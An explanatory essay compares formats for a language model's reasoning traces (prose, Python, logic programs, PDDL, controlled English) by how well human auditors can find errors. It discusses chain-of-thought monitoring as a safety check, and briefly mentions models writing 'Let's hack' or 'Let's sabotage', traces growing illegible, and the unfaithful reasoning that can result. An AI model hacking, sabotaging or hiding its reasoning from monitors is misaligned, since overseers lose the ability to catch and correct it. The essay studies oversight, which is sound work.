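# Choosing the format of a model's reasoning so that people can check it

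## What auditing a model's reasoning involves

A large language model can write out intermediate steps on the way to an answer. This text is called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, and people can examine it as well as the answer. Most traces are in ordinary prose, but a model can also write its reasoning as a Python program, a set of logical rules, or a problem in a language designed for planning software. The person who checks the reasoning, the auditor, has to work in whatever format the model or its developer chose. Formats may differ in how reliably they let an auditor find mistakes, and in how much they reduce the model's accuracy and limit what it can express.

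The auditor starts with a question, a trace and an answer, and has to decide whether the reasoning is right and, if not, where it fails. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested people on this task in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Each student read ten solutions to school mathematics problems, marked each one correct or incorrect, and entered the step that contained the error in each incorrect one. The auditor has to judge the steps as well as the result, because a wrong argument can end at the right number. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, told their contractors to judge the solution rather than the final answer.

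People audit reasoning less methodically than the description suggests. Some participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) looked first at the model's plan, others went straight to the key assumptions or results, and one watched for repetition as a sign of trouble. Several lost track of the reasoning when a trace branched or included a correction, and several complained about the trace's length. Participants also checked steps against a web search or their own knowledge. An auditor therefore has to follow the argument from step to step and compare it with something outside it, such as the wording of the question.

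### One error in four formats

A hospital might give a model this rule: "A record may be released with the patient's consent or a court order, but a sealed record may never be released." Record 17 is sealed, the patient has consented, and there is no court order. The hospital may not release the record, because it is sealed. The four traces below all contain the same mistake. They treat the seal as blocking a release under a court order but not a release with consent, so they wrongly release the record.

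In prose, the trace might run as follows.

> The hospital may release a record if the patient has consented or a court has ordered release and the record is not sealed. The patient has consented to the release of record 17. The hospital may therefore release record 17.

In the opening sentence, the words "and the record is not sealed" can limit both grounds for release, as the hospital's rule requires, or only the court order. An auditor who takes the correct reading will find nothing wrong with that sentence, but can still catch the error by noticing that the conclusion follows only from the other reading. An auditor can also catch it by noticing that the question includes the fact that record 17 is sealed and the trace never uses it.

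Python is a general-purpose programming language. A model that reasons in Python writes a program, and a computer runs it to get the answer.

```python
def may_release(consented, court_order, sealed):
    return consented or court_order and not sealed

may_release(consented=True, court_order=False, sealed=True)   # True
```

This text has only one meaning, and the auditor has to know what it is. According to the *Expressions* chapter of the Python documentation, `not` binds more tightly than `and`, and `and` more tightly than `or`. Python therefore groups the line as `consented or (court_order and (not sealed))`. It also evaluates `or` from the left and stops at a true value, so it never checks `sealed` for a patient who has consented. The correct line is `(consented or court_order) and not sealed`. An auditor who reads the original from left to right will assume those brackets are there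 and approve a line that does something else.

A logic program consists of facts and rules. A solver, which is a conventional program, mechanically derives what follows from them. In answer-set programming, a common kind of logic programming, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `not sealed(R)` holds when the solver cannot derive that record R is sealed. Two rules with the same left-hand side give two independent ways to reach the same conclusion.

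```
release(R) :- consent(R).
release(R) :- court_order(R), not sealed(R).

consent(r17).  sealed(r17).
court_order(r18).
```

The solver concludes `release(r17)` from the first rule. It also correctly concludes `release(r18)`, since record 18 has a court order and no seal. Each rule is short and grouping causes no difficulty here, but the auditor must notice that the first rule lacks the condition `not sealed(R)`. The second rule may make the omission harder to notice, because an auditor who sees the seal mentioned there can easily assume that the program has dealt with it.

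The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, describes a world by the actions possible in it. Each action has a precondition and an effect, and a solver called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In PDDL, the question about record 17 becomes whether any plan ends with the record released.

```
(:action release
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (or (consented ?r)
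                    (and (court-ordered ?r)
                         (not (sealed ?r))))
  :effect (released ?r))

(:init (consented r17) (sealed r17))
(:goal (released r17))
```

The grammar in Gerevini and Long (2005) permits `or` and `not` in a precondition if the file declares that it uses them. Bacchus (2000) defines an action as applicable if and only if its precondition is true in the current state. Record 17 satisfies the `consented` branch, so the planner returns a one-step plan, `(release r17)`. PDDL puts each operator in front of its arguments and brackets every group, so the auditor need not remember any order of precedence. But the auditor must follow the brackets to see that `(not (sealed ?r))` is inside the inner `and`, next to the court order, when it should apply to the whole precondition.

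None of the three programs produces a warning, because Python, the solver and the planner all correctly run the code they are given. The error is in the formalization, the translation of the hospital's rule into a program. Testing a few cases is only a partial safeguard. Consent, court order and seal can combine in eight ways, and the faulty rule gives the wrong result only in the two where the patient has consented and the record is sealed. An auditor who tests a sealed record with only a court order will see the program correctly refuse and will miss the error.

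### Legibility, faithfulness and preference

A format is legible to the extent that an auditor can read the reasoning and tell, reliably and with little effort, whether it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI use "legible" in nearly this sense and divide checkability into two requirements. Completeness means that the model produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects incorrect solutions, including ones written to deceive. Both are necessary because a checker who accepts every solution will accept the correct ones but catch no errors.

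Their experiment also shows that a model's solutions can become less legible as its accuracy rises. When they trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose, but contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work. A different training method, which rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check, kept the solutions as legible as at the start. The resulting model was less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax.

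Other researchers use "legibility" in a weaker sense. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines a trace as legible if a person can read and follow it, even if the reasoning is confused or wrong. It separately scores "coverage", which is whether the trace contains every step a reader would need to reach the same output. An automated grader gave five models average legibility scores between 97 and 100 percent. These scores suggest that the traces are readable, but they don't measure how often a reader would catch a mistake, even in a trace as easy to follow as the prose one about record 17.

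Faithfulness is the degree to which the displayed reasoning produced the answer, whereas legibility is how well a reader can follow that reasoning. A model might reach an answer first and then write a clear, valid argument for it. An auditor could confirm every step of that argument and still not know why the model gave that answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives one example with evidence of faithfulness but poor monitoring, and another with successful monitoring but unverified faithfulness. In the first, models analysed code for security flaws. Altering one model's internal activity along a direction linked to a stated reasoning step changed some of its verdicts, which is some evidence that the step mattered. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the trace and a reference answer,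 assigned that model's analyses exactly the right grade only 42 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53 percent. The jury also unanimously accepted an analysis that two human reviewers rejected, which was based on a false claim about how C functions handle null characters. In the second example, a monitor correctly identified answers that had changed under a hint from a supposed authority, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. This example is weaker because a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor.

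The text an auditor sees may also differ from what the model wrote. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw trace from a provider's summary of it and from an explanation written for users. A summary can omit the hesitations and self-corrections that would have shown an auditor where to look, and can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

Whether readers like a format is a separate question from whether it helps them find errors. Some studies measure little beyond readers' impressions. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people rated traces on five-point scales for qualities such as comprehensibility and interpretability, but nobody in that part of the study had to find an error. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) collected both preferences and error judgements from 50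 people, using six ways of arranging prose. A layout that states a plan and then carries it out was the most popular, with 26 percent of votes for overall favourite, against 22 percent for plain step-by-step reasoning. But people reading the favourite wrongly reported errors in 19.2 percent of correct traces, compared with 7.7 percent for the plain version. The gap in votes amounts to two people, and each error rate is based on fewer than 50 judgements, so the study is better evidence that people can prefer a format they check less accurately than of how large the difference in accuracy is.

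### How to measure an auditor's work

Five measures recur in experiments on checking, and most of the confusion between them comes from what each one divides by.

The detection rate is the share of flawed traces that auditors judge to be flawed. Localization accuracy is the share of flawed traces in which auditors point to the step that contains the error. This is harder than detection, because an auditor can be right that something is wrong with the record-release program and still point to the wrong line. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct traces that auditors judge to be flawed.

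Checking time is how long an auditor spends on a trace. It matters because auditing costs money and because it affects how the other figures compare. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit and recorded averages of about a minute per solution, so a detection rate from their study would not be directly comparable with one obtained under the 45-second limit of Kirchner and colleagues. Confidence is how sure auditors are of their judgements, and it is useful only to the extent that it matches their accuracy. Auditors who say they are 80 percent sure should be right about 80 percent of the time.

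A single accuracy figure, the share of traces that auditors judge correctly, is a poor substitute for all this. Suppose a model produces 1,000 traces, 50 of them flawed, and auditors have a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

| | Auditor flags it | Auditor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct traces | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

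The auditors judge 900 of the 1,000 traces correctly, an accuracy of 90 percent. An auditor who approved every trace unread would score 95 percent. Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, about a third, so whoever follows them up will spend most of that time on sound reasoning. The passed traces are much more reliable, with only 5 of the 860 flawed. In general, if *p* is the share of traces that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If half the traces were flawed, 90 percent of the same auditors' flags would be right. To reach that figure with 5 percent flawed, they would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about half a percent.

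The mix of traces in an experiment can also distort accuracy in the other direction. Zhou and colleagues showed each participant nine flawed solutions and one correct one. Their abstract reports an "error detection rate" of 73.5 percent for ordinary text and 85.6 percent for the best of their interactive displays, but these figures are accuracy over all ten solutions. A participant who marked every solution incorrect would have scored 90 percent. The study also asked participants to identify the faulty step, which partly protects against this problem because a participant can't locate errors by marking everything incorrect.

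One remedy is the score used in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which multiplies a monitor's true-positive rate (detection) by a combined rate of correctly leaving things unflagged. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores zero. This is better than accuracy, but a single number still doesn't show which kind of mistake the monitor makes, and the two kinds are seldom equally harmful.

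Rarity may also change how people behave. In visual search experiments, people miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early result in which misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students looking for cancerous blood cells missed 51.1 percent of them when one image in ten showed such a cell. Taking the majority vote of seven students increased the misses, because the typical student was already wrong about those cells more often than right. In a field experiment, the same researchers reduced misses by asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no, which is one practical reason to record confidence.

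Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that observers were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. As targets become rarer, misses usually rise and false alarms fall. All of this work concerns images, and whether it carries over to reasoning traces is an open question. If it does, experiments in which half or more of the traces are flawed will overstate how many errors auditors catch in ordinary use. Comparing formats also requires measuring both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because a notation that makes readers more suspicious without improving their ability to spot errors will raise both.

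### Five positions on format

Supporters of prose argue that almost anyone can read it and that it can express almost any kind of reasoning. Supporters of Python answer that a program has one exact meaning, that a computer can run it, and that many people already read code. Logic programs state each rule separately, much as laws and policies do, and leave the derivation to a solver. Planning languages do something similar for actions. They state every precondition and effect, and a planner works out the sequence. Another option is to let the model reason in whatever way gives the best answers and translate the result for the auditor afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a version of this, which separates the chain of thought from the proof of correctness, to avoid the legibility tax.

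## The case for ordinary prose

The argument for prose has four premises. Nearly anyone who might have to check a model's reasoning can read prose. Prose can express judgement, doubt and vague concepts. Models have had more practice with prose than with any programming language or formal logic. And the auditor reads what the model wrote, so no errors can come from translating it into code. If all four are true, prose lets the most people check the reasoning, covers the most questions and adds the fewest mistakes.

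Record 17 illustrates the first premise. A hospital records clerk who has never programmed can compare the prose trace with the rule, but would have to learn some Python to check the program.

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Ling, Fang and colleagues, argues that code is too weak for many kinds of reasoning, such as those involving quantifiers ("for all", "if there exists") and nuances such as "likely" or moral judgement. The point about quantifiers is overstated, since Python's `all` and `any` handle them for finite collections and a rule in a logic program already applies to every object that fits it. The point about nuance is stronger. Suppose the hospital could also release a record "where the patient would reasonably expect it". A program has to take reasonable expectation as a yes-or-no input or calculate it using an invented threshold. Either way, somebody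 makes the judgement before the program runs, where the auditor can't see it. In prose, the model can set out the reasons for and against, and the auditor can disagree with them.

The best-known defence of reasoning in human language is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes. Its argument starts with the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. Information in a Transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can get back to the earlier layers only through the text the model has already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through that text. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the text is readable, and a model could in principle give words private meanings. But models first learn language from human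 writing, which gives them what the paper calls a "natural language prior", a strong tendency to use words as people do. Together these make up the "externalized reasoning property", meaning that on hard enough tasks a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) attributed this to luck, because models might have reasoned in opaque vectors instead.

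Korbak and colleagues mainly want to catch misbehaviour, as when a model writes "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Readers can spot a sentence like that even in careless prose, but they can easily miss a condition attached to the wrong half of a rule. The paper therefore supports using prose to reveal a model's intentions more strongly than it supports using prose to find mistakes in honest reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model for reasoning in a particular style might make the trace a less faithful record of how the model decides, which is another reason to leave the format alone.

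The fourth premise is that prose avoids translation, but that does not prevent misreadings. The prose trace about record 17 contained the same mistake as the three programs. Supporters of prose can tighten it in two ways.

### Numbering the premises

Ling and colleagues designed a format called Natural Program. The model first lists the facts and the question as numbered premises. Each reasoning step then gets the next number and cites the premises or earlier steps it uses. In this format, the faulty trace about record 17 would look like this.

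```
#1. The hospital may release a record with the patient's consent
    or a court order, but may never release a sealed record.
#2. Record 17 is sealed.
#3. The patient has consented to the release of record 17.
#4. No court has ordered the release of record 17.
#5. May the hospital release record 17?
#6. (by #1 #3 #5) Final Step: The patient has consented,
    so the hospital may release record 17.
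```

The citations let an auditor check step 6 against three lines and ignore the rest. They also show that no step uses premise 2, that the record is sealed. But an auditor who reads only the cited lines won't see that premise, and can catch the error only by noticing that the rule depends on a fact the step doesn't supply. Checking the uncited premises separately would also catch the error, though the auditor would then have to check premise 4 too, which the trace leaves out harmlessly.

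Ling and colleagues tested the format by having GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, check reasoning that people had already labeled as sound or unsound. When the model judged an ordinary trace all at once, it approved almost everything, with a detection rate of 7 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. When it judged Natural Program steps one at a time, seeing only the cited premises, detection rose to 54 percent and false alarms to 15 percent. When it saw all the premises at every step, detection was 48 percent and false alarms were 34 percent, so hiding irrelevant lines mainly reduced false alarms. The method failed on a task of joining the last letters of words, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and the checker caught only 6 percent of errors. GPT-3.5-turbo is weak by today's standards, and these results don't show how much numbered premises help a person.

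The check still missed one kind of error. In one question, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies and gets more pennies, and the model must work out how many pennies she has. The model treated "pennies" as a unit of money and converted the quarters into 250 pennies. The step cited its premise and the multiplication was right, so the check passed it. Numbering shows which sentence a step relies on, but it doesn't settle what that sentence means.

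### Fixing the grammar

A controlled natural language is a restricted form of English whose rules give each sentence one formal meaning, and a program can translate the sentence into logic. Attempto Controlled English, developed at the University of Zurich, is among the best known. A model following its rules could write the hospital's policy like this.

```
If a record has a consent or has a court-order, and does not have a seal
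then the record is releasable.
```

*Attempto Controlled English for Knowledge Representation* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2008) explains that "and" binds more tightly than "or" unless a comma comes before the "and". With the comma, the missing seal is a condition on both grounds for release, as the hospital intends. Without it, the seal matters only for a court order, and the sentence becomes the faulty rule. Python has the same order of precedence, but its readers know that the notation has rules to look up. Someone reading Attempto may take the sentence for ordinary English and not suspect that the comma affects who gets the record.

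Logical English, which Robert Kowalski and colleagues designed as a readable form of logic programming, uses indentation to show grouping.

```
a record may be released
if the record has consent
    or the record has a court order
and it is not the case that
    the record is sealed.
```

Here the layout shows that the two grounds belong together and that the seal blocks both. But the author has to declare phrases such as "*a record* may be released" as templates. The solver treats each template as a label with slots, so it does not interpret "may" as permission, although readers will. Both languages also require the translation that prose was supposed to avoid, because the model has to restate the hospital's rule in a fixed grammar and can get it wrong. Neither language can easily express "likely" or "reasonably". Researchers have run experiments to test whether people understand controlled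 English better than logical symbols.

### How readers judge mathematical proofs

Even in mathematics, where writers try to be exact and readers have trained for years, readers can disagree about whether a prose argument is valid. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The argument derived the integral of 1/*x* by integrating *x* to the power *k* and letting *k* approach −1, without justifying the required swap of a limit and an integral. About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument and the rest rejected it. Those who accepted it were less confident, but most kept to their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

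Many of the mathematicians who accepted the proof had presumably not overlooked anything, since the objection didn't change their minds. They disagreed about how large a step an author may leave to the reader. Auditors of a model's prose will face the same question, and two careful auditors can judge the same trace differently unless someone tells them which omissions count as errors. A program leaves less room for this disagreement because a computer can't run a missing step.

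Filling gaps also takes work that untrained readers tend not to do. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and beginning undergraduates as they judged short proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently to work out the unstated reason one line followed from another. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as the formulas. Almost anyone can read the sentences in a piece of prose, but fewer people check the connections between them, as an auditor needs to do.

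Rearranging the prose helps only partly. The mathematician Uri Leron proposed "structured proofs", which give the main idea first and leave supporting arguments to lower levels. In *Comprehending Leron's Structured Proofs* (2011), Fuller and colleagues tested them on students. Students who read the structured version were better at recognising a good summary of the proof, but not reliably better at other questions about it, such as why a particular line was justified. For an auditor looking for a bad step, understanding why a line is justified matters more than recognising a good summary.

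Models also leave gaps in their reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took 84,396 traces from 12 open models and gave small models progressively longer portions of them, to see how soon they could finish the problem. If a trace skips steps that only a strong model can fill in, the small model gets stuck. More accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for usefulness, though Kimi-K2-Thinking, another of the top performers, ranked first. Emmons and colleagues had given GPT-OSS-120B nearly 97 percent for coverage, but their grader was a capable model, which may fill in missing steps without counting them as gaps. The small models are only stand-ins for human readers, but they had to use the traces rather than rate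 them.

### When the prose stops being readable

Everything so far assumes that the trace is in recognisable prose. That was true in the study by Emmons and colleagues, where no trace scored below the midpoint of the legibility scale. But they graded only traces that ended in a correct answer, reasoning that a confused model writes badly and would distort the measurement. An auditor can't exclude the traces that end in wrong answers, because most of the errors worth finding will be in them.

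In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examines 14 models and reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, often made reasoning traces illegible to people and AI monitors while the answers stayed readable. Claude models were the exception. Legibility was worse on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its trace, accuracy fell by 53 percent, so the illegible parts seem to have contributed something. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were correct no more often than its more legible ones. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the definitions differ. *CLORE* (2026), for example, counts text that is irrelevant to the task as well as text that nobody can interpret.

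A more common problem is that models switch languages partway through their reasoning. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models do this more as tasks get harder but still tend to answer in the user's language, so a user who sees only the answer would not know. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced the mixing of English and Chinese to reinforcement learning, and found that restricting a model to one language significantly lowered its accuracy on a standard set of math problems.

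In its 2025 report on the model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek describes an earlier version whose traces mixed languages and were hard to read. To reduce the mixing in R1, it added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. Emmons and colleagues still found R1 occasionally switching to Chinese.

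Requiring readable reasoning can reduce accuracy more when the reader knows neither English nor Chinese. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a clear drop in accuracy when models reason only in Korean. Reasoning mostly in English, with key terms left in Korean, did best in most cases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that forcing a model to think in the reader's language often makes it less accurate, with weaker results in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. Two premises of the argument for prose therefore conflict, because models are most practised in English prose but people need prose in their own language. An auditor in Seoul who insists on Korean may get legible reasoning but less accurate answers, as might someone who insists on a formal notation.

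Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that prose is becoming harder to rely on, even in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects similar statements from other companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models but still legible. In a report on one incident, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would not have followed the original.

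OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra can complete a greatly expanded set of tasks with no chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues argued that hard reasoning has to pass through the text, but that holds for fewer tasks as models manage more without it. This is a problem for every format, since a Python trace would be no more complete than a prose one.

### Raw traces and summaries

Many auditors never see the prose the model wrote. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the companies' APIs returned only summaries of the reasoning. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the companies' documentation as of May 2026 and also found that OpenAI withholds raw traces, as a safety measure. Ansari reports that Google shows the full reasoning in a developer console but returns only a cryptographic signature through its API. The two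 accounts conflict most over Anthropic, which Ansari lists as returning the raw trace on request. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models described the returned text as a summary, which supports Roytburg and colleagues, at least for those models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide the full trace, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists this as a feature.

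The fourth premise fails if an auditor has only a summary of the trace, because a summary is a translation and the auditor can't compare it with the original. If the model's trace about record 17 contained "consent is enough, the seal only matters for court orders", the summary might read "checked the conditions for release", omitting the error.

Companies have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could train their own models on it and that it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the answer. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders instead, as several developers did when they shared raw traces with the evaluation organisation METR for a risk assessment in early 2026. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show traces to ordinary users. A company whose customers read the reasoning would be under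 pressure to train it to look safe, which might make it less useful for checking the model.

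## The case for Python programs

When a model reasons in Python, it writes the steps as a program, and an interpreter, the software that runs Python code, computes the answer. With prose, the model has to work out the answer itself. The case for Python depends on how much checking the interpreter can save the auditor.

Two papers introduced the approach in November 2022. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) called it Program-Aided Language Models, and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) described nearly the same method. The model usually sees a few sample questions, each with a program that solves it. It then writes a similar program for the new question, giving each quantity a descriptive name. The interpreter runs the program, and the result is the answer.

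### What the interpreter takes over

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves and sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon. A grocery store then returns 6 unsold loaves. The problem is to find how many loaves the bakery has left. A model reasoning in prose answered 62 instead of 74 because it subtracted the returned loaves. The same mistake in Python might look like this:

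```python
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold = 93 + 39
loaves_returned = 6
loaves_left = loaves_baked - loaves_sold - loaves_returned   # 62
```

The interpreter adds 93 and 39, carries the total into the last line and subtracts from left to right, so the auditor doesn't have to. The auditor can also be sure that these lines produce 62, whereas a prose trace can contain correct reasoning and still state the wrong number. But a minus sign in place of a plus is valid Python, so the auditor still has to work out that `loaves_returned` means loaves coming back to the bakery and that the last line should therefore add them. The auditor also has to compare 200, 93, 39 and 6 with the question. The interpreter always follows the correct order of operations, but the auditor needs to know what that order is, as the program for record 17 showed.

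Variable names are a reader's main link between the program and the question, though the interpreter treats them as arbitrary labels. Models rely on them too. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names in their sample programs with single letters, the share of school mathematics problems that the model solved fell from 71.8 to 59.0 percent. Adding explanatory comments brought it back up to 69.0 percent. Neither names nor comments change what the program does, so either can misdescribe the code.

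Both papers also cut back on comments. Gao and colleagues left them out of their mathematics examples because the comments didn't improve accuracy. When Chen and colleagues gave the model no examples, it sometimes reasoned in comments instead of code, so they made it less likely to write `#`, which starts a Python comment. Both groups made these choices with the model's score in mind, but an auditor might have wanted the comments.

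Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial reports. In 47 percent, the program had put a wrong value into a variable. In 33 percent the logic was wrong, in 15 percent both were wrong, and in the remaining 5 percent the answer was actually right. They attributed none of the failures to calculation. An auditor can find the most common error, a wrong value, without much programming knowledge by comparing the number in a line such as `revenue_2019 = 4510` with the table it came from.

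Having an interpreter do the arithmetic made the models of 2022 much more accurate. Gao and colleagues' model solved 72.0 percent of the problems when the interpreter ran its programs, compared with 23.2 percent when the model had to work out the results itself. Current models make far fewer arithmetic errors, but even when the model would have been right, using an interpreter saves the auditor from checking the arithmetic. The benefit grows with the length of the calculation. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that gets each addition right 90 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of getting 50 in a row right. A program can express the 50 additions as a loop of a few lines, which also gives the auditor much less to read. Python libraries can also solve equations, so the auditor only needs to check that the equation fits the question.

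Neither paper asked people to find errors in the programs. This division of the checking follows from how Python works, and it doesn't show how well auditors find such errors.

### Why Python, and what testing adds

Programs in many languages have an exact meaning and can be run. The argument for Python in particular is that more people and models can use it. Benson (2026) combined four popularity rankings and put Python first. Python's popularity suggests that a company could find auditors who can read it, although experiments show that even trained readers make mistakes when reading code.

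Gao and colleagues point out that models have also seen far more Python in training than any specialised notation. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks without naming a language, and the models used Python for 90 to 97 percent of their solutions. Even for projects that needed high speed, where Python is a poor choice, they used it 58 percent of the time. The languages they recommended when asked were also a poor predictor of the ones they used. The study is therefore better evidence that models habitually use Python than that they write it accurately.

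The strongest argument for the format may be that people can test it. The hospital's rule is that a sealed record may never be released. An auditor can turn that rule into a test of the faulty `may_release` function without reading the function.

```python
from itertools import product

for consented, court_order, sealed in product([True, False], repeat=3):
    if sealed and may_release(consented, court_order, sealed):
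        print(consented, court_order, sealed)
```

This code goes through all eight combinations and prints the two in which the function releases a sealed record. A prose trace covers only the case the model was given. The auditor could ask the model about the other seven, but the model might reason differently each time.

An auditor can't try every possible input to the bakery program, but changing one input is enough to expose the error. The program gives 68 with no returned loaves and 62 with six returned, so returning bread appears to reduce the stock. The auditor has to think of that test, though, and someone who has misread the question may write a test that the faulty program passes.

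Chen and colleagues also warn that running a model's code is risky because it could contain commands that delete files. They therefore stopped the model from importing additional modules, though they accept that this restriction might make the method less useful for other tasks.

### Steps that Python cannot run

The main objection to Python, raised by Ling and colleagues, is that code cannot express many of the steps in ordinary reasoning. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting how often someone is sarcastic. The counting is easy to program, but a function that detects sarcasm would have to handle endless special cases. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their method is a poor fit for commonsense questions.

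A model that has to produce working code can make the judgement itself and write only the result into the program, as with the question of what a patient would reasonably expect. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the question is how many vegetables are in a list that also includes tables and fridges. The program lists only the vegetables and adds up their quantities. *MuSR* (2023) tried the method on assigning people to tasks. The program gives each person a number for skill at each task and each pair a number for how well they work together, then adds up the scores for each option. The sum is exact, but the auditor can't tell from it why one person scored higher than another.

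Chain of Code deals with this by letting the model call functions that don't exist, such as `is_sarcastic(sentence)`. The interpreter runs the program line by line and records the program state, which is the value of every variable. When a line fails, the system gives the language model the question, the earlier lines and the history of the state. The model writes what the state should be after that line, and the interpreter continues from there.

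Suppose a program sets `answer` to 0, adds the result of `is_sarcastic("you don't say")`, and then adds 1. Python runs the first line but can't run the second, so the model handles that line. It judges the phrase sarcastic and changes `answer` to 1. Python then runs the third line and gets 2.

A function call gives each judgement a name, an input and a visible result. In another of the paper's examples, a program counts 7 fruits in a list, leaving out a pepper. An auditor who considers a pepper a fruit can find the `is_fruit` call that rejected it and correct the total to 8. The vegetable program has no such call, so an auditor would have to notice what was missing from the list.

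Chain of Code offers a weaker guarantee than Program-Aided Language Models, where the answer is right if the program is right, because every line the model simulates must also be right. The system also gives the model any line that raises an error, even if the line needs no judgement. A misspelled variable name would normally stop a Python program and alert the auditor, but here the model can supply a plausible value and the program continues. Auditors therefore need to see which lines the model simulated and ask why Python couldn't run them.

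On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the combined method scored 84 percent, compared with 48 percent for Python alone and 57 percent when the model simulated every line. People answered the questions as a baseline and averaged 68 percent, but nobody tested whether they could find errors in the programs.

### Traces in Python form

A model can also simulate the whole program. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) develops Program Trace Prompting, in which the prompt describes each kind of reasoning step as if it were a Python function. It gives the step's name, its purpose, and the types of its input and output, such as text or true/false. The prompt also includes sample traces but not the functions' code, which in many cases nobody could write. For a new question, the model writes the trace that such a program would have printed. No interpreter runs anything, so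 the format can cover the same judgements as prose.

One task is to decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible. This is a shortened version of a faulty trace for a sentence in which the soccer player Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown.

```
sport_for('Santi Cazorla')       ->  'soccer'
sport_for('scored a touchdown.') ->  'NFL football and rugby'
consistent_sports('rugby', 'NFL football and rugby')  ->  True
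```

Each line is reasonable on its own, but the last step receives "rugby" when the first step returned "soccer". Cohen and Cohen call this a non-local error because the fault lies in how the steps fit together. If the first line had returned "rugby", the error would have been local, and an auditor who knew what Cazorla plays could have caught it there.

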